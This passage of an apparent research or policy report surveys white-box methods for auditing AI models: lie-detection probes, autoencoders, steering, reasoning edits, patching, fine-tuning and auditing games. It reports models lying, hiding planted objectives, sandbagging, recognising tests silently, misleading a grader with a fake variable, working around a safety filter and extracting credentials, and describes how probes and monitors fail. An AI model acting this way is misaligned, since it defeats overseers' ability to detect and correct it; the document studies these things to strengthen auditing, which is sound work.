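The detection rates have not held up as well as the AUROCs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an apparent discrepancy between the published method and the released code. The probe classifies a reply by its average token score, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the chats. When they set the threshold from the averages instead, the detection rate on the role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold.

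The same researchers, who work at UK AISI, refitted the probe for 31 open-weight models and tested it on trivia answers the models gave when told to lie or to be honest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly left unflagged. The median was 0.84, and more capable models tended to score higher. On models that the researchers had trained to lie, the probe's accuracy fell close to chance.

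Larger probes with more varied training data can do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source and read activations from six layers. After each action by an AI agent, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote the agent's answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. An agreement that covers this method has to let the auditor write part of the model's reply.

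They tested these probes on agents that pursued a hidden side task during ordinary work. In one set of environments, the probes' best AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was sometimes much wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor did.

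A much simpler method sometimes matched the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models with hidden goals whether they had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most complex probe. This method needs output probabilities but not activations, so an auditor should try it before asking for more access.

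### What a probe may track instead of a lie

An obvious weakness of the main probe in Goldowsky-Dill et al. is that its training examples are labeled by whether the model was instructed to be dishonest. A classifier that detects only that instruction would fit the data perfectly.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes for confusions of this sort. They asked models factual questions under an ordinary prompt and under 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Initially each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it. They then put the true and the false answers under the same persona prompt, so that recognising the prompt no longer helped.

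Another of their tests compared correct answers that break an instruction with wrong answers that follow it. The model is told to give the answer to a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the test compares answers such as "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe always ranked the correct answer as more truthful.

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the persona prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
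|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, opposite instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, asks "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.170 is far below chance, so the probe usually ranked the obedient wrong answer above the correct one. The persona results are more open to dispute because von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the persona. Someone who thinks that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying would count those results less against the probes, but that objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic results.

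A probe meant to detect truth may instead track the answer the model was instructed to give, and a held-out test can miss this. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows why, using questions with two possible answers. When the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is also the prescribed answer, so these examples can't distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other. When the instructions call for a false answer, the labels are opposites, and a probe with an AUROC of *p* for truth has an AUROC of exactly 1 − *p* for the prescribed answer. A truth score far below chance therefore doesn't show that the model has lost track of the truth, because the probe may only be following the prescribed answer. In one experiment, two probes were both perfect on held-out examples of ordinary compliance but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of trials in which truth and the prescribed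 answer differed.

Better training data can remove the confusions that researchers know about. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe partly on examples in which the system prompt called for the wrong answer. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) traced the fragility of probes on Google's Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. Training on more varied styles of text brought the mean AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98.

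Other confusions probably remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, but scored 0.171 when both answers appeared under the persona prompt. An auditor should therefore list whatever tends to accompany a lie in the training examples, such as an instruction, a topic or a tone, and include test examples that separate each of these from lying.

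### The shortage of certain lies

To measure how many lies a probe misses, an auditor needs examples that are certainly lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be carrying out a learned reflex. A model told to play a liar may be following instructions in what it treats as fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a false statement may be honest.

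Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both do this, but they still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Their automated checker disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies in one published dataset.

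They also point out that testing these detectors is circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies that are detectable in at least some setting, and a miss rate measured on such a set provides little evidence about lies that no current method can expose. They conclude that today's detectors could contribute to a wider audit but can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G".

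Even an accurate probe covers only the inputs someone runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, their probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt described a free user, it flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that, in its free-tier role, the model may in effect believe it has no such goal. An auditor who tried only the free-tier prompt would have found almost nothing, so auditors with internal access still have to guess which inputs matter.

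### Turning activations into features and text

A probe can find only what its labels describe. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers train them to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, or "feature", and each *a* measures how active that feature is. For any given input, almost every *a* is zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. In Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic identified features for policy violations and for concealed or deceptive actions.

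Results on practical tasks have been disappointing. Seth and Sankarapu cite several papers in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes or random baselines, and note that researchers at Google DeepMind have shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They also cite the main counterargument, largely from Anthropic, that tools for examining a model's internals are becoming practical for narrower jobs such as finding hidden objectives or overt sabotage.

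Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for both sides in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Sparse autoencoder features for "ends with 91" were already active as it read the problem, which suggests that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Here the features helped to check a specific explanation for behavior that might look like deception. In another experiment, the features did not reliably help an AI agent find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The agent found a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the motive behind the habits.

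The main subject of the paper is a newer method, natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Researchers start with two copies of the model under study. They train one, the verbalizer, to describe a list of activations in words, and the other, the reconstructor, to recover the list from the description alone. A description earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. With *h* as the original list and *h′* as the reconstruction, training minimises the average of:

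‖h − h′‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

That formula does not reward true descriptions. To get readable text at all, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by another Claude model, which may have introduced biases. The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check a quotation against the transcript but has no such check for a statement about the model's internal reasoning.

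Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden motive in only 12–15% of attempts with this method, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Success depended on the layer. A verbalizer trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while verbalizers trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

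Natural language autoencoders need different access terms from probes, because the verbalizer is a modified copy of the model and handing it over would give away something close to the weights. The developer would have to host the verbalizer and return descriptions of the auditor's transcripts. Running it also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agreement should therefore specify in advance which tokens to read, or let the auditor choose.

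### Awareness of tests that models don't mention

These methods have detected evaluation awareness in models that don't express it. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took simulated conversations from its automated behavioural audit, removed those that openly mentioned testing, and applied a verbalizer to the activations just before each of the model's replies. A language model then graded the verbalizer's descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview thought it was in a test.

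| What Anthropic found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

In one conversation, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to buy highly enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

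The usual comparison, 6.5% against 0.8%, leaves out the 0.3% of turns with both signs. When those are included, the model expressed awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the verbalizer detected it in only about a quarter of them. Some of the misses may have occurred because the model became suspicious while writing its reply. Even so, the verbalizer may well have missed unspoken awareness too, so a low verbalizer rate would be weak evidence that a model hadn't recognised a test.

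As a control, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company and found signs of test awareness in the activations in seven of them (0.3%) and none in the text. The contrast with the test scenarios suggests the verbalizer was detecting something real. But Anthropic notes that false signs could be more common in high-stakes real conversations, which would be a fairer comparison with its dramatic test scenarios. It also built a probe for test awareness from pairs of prompts, with and without a statement that the situation was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

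Purely unspoken awareness appeared in 6.5% of turns, but 28.7% of conversations had at least one such turn.

For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different measure. They read the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and counted the transcript if any one of the resulting descriptions showed awareness of being tested. According to Anthropic's summary, this method found awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

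The 16% and the 6.5% are not comparable, since they cover different models, tests and units. Flagging a transcript for any hit among 50 tokens also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In the researchers' sample of real coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method may have detected the topic, as a probe can. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response.

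Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions, and some evidence supports that use. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test, although several of the differences were within the noise.

An easier alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but the question may prompt it to notice clues it had overlooked, and a deceptive model could say no. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect test awareness or sandbagging, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. That seems right for tests where the model rarely mentions it. Internal evidence adds less where a model already says it might be in a test in almost every episode, as Mythos 5.2 did for UK AISI.

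Apollo also argues that developers will find it harder to train signals out of activations than out of text. This may be true, but a probe can fail without anyone trying to defeat it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after further model training that did not target the probes. An auditor should therefore retest a probe on the version of the model the developer intends to release.

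### Whether a detected concept affects behaviour

A model can represent an idea without acting on it. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. The verbalizer's output described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about grading. Anthropic did not test whether this apparent thought about a grader affected what the model did.

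The meaning of an active feature can also be unclear. In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model planned a workaround, and features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active. However, the verbalizer described the model as viewing the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. An auditor with only the feature readings might have reported deliberate wrongdoing.

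Test awareness raises the same question. Some of Anthropic's scenarios produced much more unspoken awareness of being tested than others, but Mythos Preview's alignment scores did not obviously differ between them. That is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios also differed in subject and stakes, which could have hidden an effect of awareness. A better experiment would keep the scenario fixed, weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, and measure whether it behaves worse.

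## Evidence from changing a model's activations, reasoning or training

Reading a model's activations shows only what occurs together. Suppose a probe for test awareness scores high whenever a model refuses to buy uranium. The awareness may cause the refusals, or the dramatic request may cause both, in which case the model would refuse just as firmly if it believed the request was real. More readings won't distinguish these explanations, but if a tester reduces the awareness and refusals become rarer, the awareness was probably contributing to them. Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on several Claude models, weakening their representations of being tested while leaving the scenarios unchanged.

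| Method | What changes | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A direction in the activations while the model writes | To read activations once, then alter them as the model runs |
| Editing the reasoning | The text the model writes before it answers | The raw chain of thought, and a way to make the model continue from an altered version |
| Activation patching | Activations at one place, swapped for those from another input | To read and overwrite activations at chosen layers and tokens |
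| Fine-tuning | The weights | A training interface and use of the resulting model |
| Checkpoint comparison | Nothing new, since training has already made the change | The same access to two or more checkpoints |

None of these methods requires the auditor to have a copy of the weights, but the auditor should choose the inputs and the changes, because a developer could choose ones that produce a favorable result.

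### Steering away from test awareness

To build a steering vector, a tester writes a pair of prompts that differ in one idea. In one of Anthropic's pairs, a prompt describes an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and its partner describes an AI having a conversation with a user. The tester records the activations for both and subtracts:

v = h(testing) − h(conversation)

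While the model works on some other task, software then takes a multiple of this vector away from its activations:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. With h = (3, 1, 1), v = (2, 0, −1) and α = 0.5, the altered list h′ is (2, 1, 1.5). Adding αv instead of subtracting it would strengthen the idea.

Anthropic scaled its vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of the activations in the model's middle layer. It steered Opus 4.6 at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept garbled output negligible. As a control, it also steered with vectors made from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". If the control vectors change the model's behaviour as much as the awareness vectors do, the change probably comes from disturbing the activations rather than from the idea the awareness vectors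 represent.

The table shows what happened in Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. Normal rates are those without steering.

| Model | Strength | Awareness vectors with a clear effect | Behaviour that rose most | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.1 | 1 of 4 | Helping with misuse, obeying harmful system prompts | To above Opus 4.5's normal rate of misbehaviour, but below Sonnet 4.5's |
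| Mythos Preview (early version) | 0.1 | All 3, unevenly | Helping with misuse | To a level still below the normal rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.01 | 1 of 3 | Accepting unverifiable authorisation, bypassing approval steps | Comparable to or larger than the effects of the control vectors |

Anthropic calls most of these increases modest or moderate. The comparisons with other models help show how large the increases are, but they aren't a fair ranking of the models, since steering might have made the other models worse too.

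Steering had little effect on the most alarming behaviours. Opus 4.6 almost never sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime or resorted to blackmail, with or without steering. Mythos Preview's average deception score rose slightly, but Anthropic reports that no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. In Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, though still modest.

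The result for Mythos 5, the most recent of these models, is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic used 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. Some control vectors may have affected misbehaviour about as much as the one effective awareness vector did. However, only the awareness vector clearly reduced how often the model mentioned tests, so the result is probably not just a side effect of disturbing the model's activations. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that test awareness may do more to make the model act on concerns than to make it notice them. The white-box part of Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 reports readings of activations but no steering test.

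Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in Opus 4.6. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Alternatively, it may detect misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and it would do the same with real requests. In that case, the score without steering is more accurate. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the model considers that it may be in a test during real attempts at misuse, but Anthropic said in June that it had no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

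### How steering results mislead

A steering vector usually represents more than one concept. Anthropic cites work by Aranguri and Bloom suggesting that suppressing the testing-versus-conversation vector may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and its own experiments supported this. This was the only vector with a clear effect on Opus 4.6, so the model may have helped more with misuse partly because it was friendlier and readier to help anyone.

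Steering can also leave much of a model's awareness of being tested in place. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 during its blackmail test and then translated activations at 50 random tokens per transcript into text. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, but its rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't show what the model would do if it were convinced the situation was real. An agreement that relies on steering should require measuring the awareness that remains.

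Weakening and strengthening a feature can both reduce the same behaviour. In one coding session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign its work and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Anthropic replayed the session while steering a feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening the feature reduced searching for credentials because the model didn't consider it and used ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced it, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. A tester who steered in only one direction would conclude that the feature causes the behaviour (if they weakened it) or prevents it (if they strengthened it). Testers should therefore try both directions and several strengths.

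Averages can hide opposite effects in different scenarios. Anthropic describes cases, based on readings of an early version of Mythos 5.1, in which the model apparently believed it was in a fake environment testing whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested might improve its behaviour in such cases and worsen it in others. The average could then stay the same, so auditors should get the results for each scenario.

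Steering is still useful for finding unexpected causes. Anthropic collected real sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, cut each one off just before that point, and had the model continue. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. Without these results, an auditor looking for the causes of recklessness might well have built a probe for anger instead of calm.

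### Editing the reasoning text

A tester can also stop a model partway through its reasoning, change a passage, and let it continue from the altered text. Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives the results and also calls for auditors to be able to steer models.

| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
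|---|---|---|
| Remove reasoning about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert reasoning about being in a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The second experiment considerably strengthens the evidence from the first, because inserting text improved o3's behaviour. If o3 had misbehaved more after the removal only because editing disrupts its reasoning, the insertion should have made its behaviour worse too.

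The two starting rates presumably differ because one set of episodes contained reasoning about tests and the other didn't. If so, removing that reasoning eliminated the whole difference between the sets, while inserting it eliminated only about half (5.9 of 11.3 percentage points). Inserted text may affect the model less than a suspicion it formed itself. The removed passages may also have contained other reasons for caution, which would make the effect of test awareness look larger than it is. Removing passages of similar length about something else would be a useful control.

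Editing a model's written reasoning is probably the easiest intervention for a developer to offer, since it involves no activations. But standard black-box access doesn't allow it, and an edit changes only what the model wrote. In some transcripts from the early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's readings suggested that the model had settled on a harmful action before it reasoned at length about whether to take it. Editing that reasoning might not change the action, even if the idea in the edited passage had influenced the decision earlier. Finding no effect from an edit is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't reacting to tests.

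Paraphrasing a model's reasoning can also help test whether it contains hidden information. A model could in principle encode extra steps in its choice of words or punctuation, which a monitor reading the text would miss. Paraphrasing should destroy most such codes. Anthropic trained copies of an early form of Opus 4.6 on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, with either the original reasoning or another model's paraphrase of it. The copies scored about the same on a mathematics competition, so any hidden code contributed little. The experiment covers only mathematics, and it can't detect reasoning that the model never writes down.

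### Activation patching

Steering changes an idea throughout a model's computation, whereas activation patching tests what one place in the model contributes. Suppose a model answers "How do I open my door without the key?" but refuses "How do I open her door without the key?" A tester can measure this difference with a refusal margin, the score of "I" (as in "I can't help") minus the score of "You" (as in "You could call a locksmith"). In this invented example, the margin is −2 for "my" and 3 for "her".

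The tester runs the "her" question and saves its activations. Then the tester runs the "my" question, overwrites the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. The effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

effect = (patched margin − (−2)) / (3 − (−2))

If patching the last token at layer 40 raises the margin to 2, the effect is 4/5, or 80%. The activation there carries most of the information that separates the refusal from the answer. If another patch raises the margin only to −1.5, the effect is 10%. With 80 layers and 10 tokens, testing every combination of layer and token takes 800 runs for this one pair of questions.

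Patching can have a large effect for a trivial reason. For example, patching the token "her" before the first layer gives an effect of 100% because it only swaps one word for the other. The tester learns something only by tracing where the information goes afterwards.

Small effects can be just as misleading. If two components can produce a refusal, the results of changing them depend on whether either one is enough or the model needs both.

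| Experiment | Either component is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on A alone in the "my" question | The model refuses | No change |
| Switch off A alone in the "her" question | No change | The model answers |
| Switch off both in the "her" question | The model answers | The model answers |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, a tester who switches off one at a time will wrongly find that neither matters. Running the experiment in the other direction as well, by restoring one component at a time while the others are off, exposes the mistake. This helps less when the computation is spread widely. If 100 components each contribute 1% of the difference in behaviour, each effect may be too small to distinguish from noise, and there are 4,950 pairs to test, as well as larger groups.

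This is a problem for the patching test that Seth and Sankarapu propose. To support a claim that a model reliably refuses certain requests, the developer would have to identify components whose removal drops the refusal rate below a threshold. A refusal mechanism with several backups might be safer than one without them, but it would be harder to identify this way. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a patching result can be predictable without involving the part of the model that matters for safety, and that a developer could train a model to have a tidy, easily found mechanism just for the test, so they also require a probe and a before-and-after comparison.

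They also expect full patching in secure hardware to be impractical for now on frontier models with more than 405 billion parameters (weights), although it can work on models with 7 to 70 billion. A successful patch establishes a claim only about the prompts tested. A jailbreak might produce harmful answers without using the same components, so the auditor should include some successful jailbreaks among the prompts.

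### Fine-tuning to uncover hidden capability

When a developer claims that a capability stays below a bound, an auditor cares more about how much the model can do when someone tries hard to elicit that capability than about which component does what. One way to measure this is to fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the relevant skill and test it on new tasks. The auditor repeats this with different data and settings, then compares the highest score with the bound.

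Suppose a model solves 12% of a set of virology tasks and is claimed to solve at most 20%. After training on 200 worked solutions to similar tasks, it solves 45%. Either it already had the knowledge and wasn't using it, or it learned from the solutions. To help tell which, the auditor can give the same training to a weaker model. If that model improves only from 10% to 14%, the solutions probably taught little, and the first model probably already had most of the knowledge.

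Testers can also change activations or weights directly, for example by suppressing a direction associated with refusal. Che and colleagues (2025) call such methods "tampering" in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* as evidence that evaluators can attack a model more effectively with access to its internal state than with queries alone. Because testers who can change a model have more options than those who can only write prompts, a capability that many tampering attempts fail to bring out is unlikely to emerge through clever prompting. Stronger tampering attempts, such as training on a better dataset, might still succeed.

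How much this matters depends on who will have access to the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the test measures the threat directly. If outsiders can only query the model, the test will tend to overstate what they can get from it, so the result is a cautious basis for an upper bound but a poor estimate of ordinary misuse.

Helpful-only versions, which developers already share with some auditors, don't entirely remove the need for fine-tuning. When testing Mythos 5, Anthropic asked a helpful-only version to design DNA fragments that could be assembled into a virus and evade screening. In two transcripts, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not try very hard to evade screening. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model's answers were worse as a result, but noted that it might be holding back elsewhere. Fine-tuning the model on the task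 itself could test for this.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging by suppressing test awareness and refusal during two sets of multiple-choice biology tasks. Scores didn't change significantly. If the model had been hiding knowledge because it noticed a test, its scores should have risen, unless too much awareness remained. The result is only weak evidence about the dangerous-capability tests Anthropic uses to decide which safeguards to apply, because those tests weren't among the tasks.

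This kind of access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune the model and access its safety classifiers could learn to bypass safeguards, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. Someone also has to control and eventually delete the model versions the auditor creates. The auditor's training examples are sensitive too, because they reveal what the test measures.

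### Comparing checkpoints

Training is an intervention, and checkpoints preserve the model before and after it. Developers usually begin with pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and includes most of the training in refusals and other safety behaviour.

To find out where Mythos Preview's misbehaviour came from, Anthropic took transcripts of the post-trained model misbehaving, cut them off just before the bad action, and had either the base model or the final model continue. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. Many of the behaviours were already present in the base model. The comparison is imperfect because the base model was continuing text that another version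 had written, and subtle faults in that text may have encouraged it to misbehave.

Finding the internal cause of such a change is much harder. Anthropic had little success tracing the changes to particular representations, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often shifted during post-training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, and turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. An auditor looking for the source of a behaviour may therefore learn more from the training data than from a second set of activations.

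The same difficulty affects the before-and-after test that Seth and Sankarapu propose, in which a developer shows that a probe's direction or a circuit for refusal emerged during safety training. A probe fitted to the final model may fail on an earlier checkpoint only because the representation has moved, so testers should fit a new probe for each checkpoint. The opposite error, in which a good safeguard fails the test, seems more serious. A base model trained on text about crimes and poisons probably represents harm already, and safety training may only connect that representation to refusal. The probe would then work both before and after safety training. It would be better to compare the effect of steering or patching the representation, which safety training should change.

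Results are more convincing when several methods address the same question. While training a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic found signs that the model was increasingly aware of being graded in some coding exercises, mostly without mentioning it. The increase didn't prove that this awareness had any effect, so the company steered the model against it to test for one. The model then hedged less about minor decisions, advertised its good conduct less and said less often that it was following instructions. Its training reward also fell, but the content of its solutions changed little.

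Anthropic then rewrote some of the exercises to look more like real use. The same habits became less common, but awareness of grading fell only modestly, so something else must also have been causing the habits. With checkpoints alone, it would have been easy to attribute the habits entirely to awareness of grading.

Checkpoints can also help detect sandbagging, since a model that learns to hide a capability partway through training should start to score worse. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked about 200 tasks for such drops and found eight. It attributed six to refusals, a quirk in the model's behavior in shorter contexts, or scores already near the maximum. The other two were tasks on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, where the model rarely refused but some later checkpoints did worse. A brief investigation suggested harmless variation, though the company didn't fully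 understand the cause. This method would miss a model that underperformed from the beginning, or one whose scores didn't fall because it became more capable as it held back more.

Comparing a model with its state before safety training usually requires the base model, which developers guard closely. The base model has little or no training in refusing requests, and a competitor could build on the expensive training it has already had. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that access to base weights raises competitive concerns, and they don't count these comparisons among the evidence that can be obtained today. For many claims, a checkpoint from just before the relevant safety training would be enough. It also isolates the cause better, because much less has changed between that checkpoint and the released model.

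## What audits with different levels of access have found

An auditor with access to a model's activations or a training interface can run tests that prompts alone don't allow, but those tests are worth running only if they find more faults. Researchers check this with auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. Few of these games vary only the auditors' access, so differences in their results may not come from access alone.

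### The game with a planted objective

The best-known game is by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a program that scores its answers. The model in this game had a hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, even where the scores were wrong. The researchers invented about 50 biases for the reward model, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, and taught the audited model about them through made-up documents. They then trained it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so.

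Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an API, and it failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as evidence about access, but no team had the weights without the training data, or the data without the weights.

| | With training data | Without training data |
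|---|---|---|
| With weights | Three teams, all successful | No team |
| API only | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

The result could also be luck. If access made no difference and three of the four teams were going to succeed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the API team was the one that failed.

Between them, the winners searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and examined the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder. Even the internal method drew on the training data, because the researchers had trained the autoencoder on the planted documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the audited model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with an ordinary autoencoder. They found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the planted documents. In the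 original Llama, though, the feature was mostly active on technical text, such as chemistry. They don't know whether this feature would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

The replication also shows how much black-box results depend on how the model was trained to conceal. In the original game, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero.

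AI agents have since replayed the original game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data, and Anthropic found that both the tools and the search were key to finding the objective. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse elsewhere.

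When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues withheld the training data from an agent auditing a similar model, the agent almost never succeeded with tools other than natural language autoencoders. The comparison is loose because the agents differed, but auditors who are given access to activations and no way to search the training data may achieve less than the three winning teams did.

Training data may reveal less in a real audit. The documents in this game described the biases explicitly, but a developer's real data is unlikely to describe an objective that arose by accident. At best, it might contain examples that rewarded the wrong behaviour, like those Anthropic found for Mythos Preview.

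### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of planting it (example conversations, or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

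An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
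| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer. Persona sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for these methods and ran them all at once.

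The five white-box tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, still less than the best black-box tools achieved. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confessing, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

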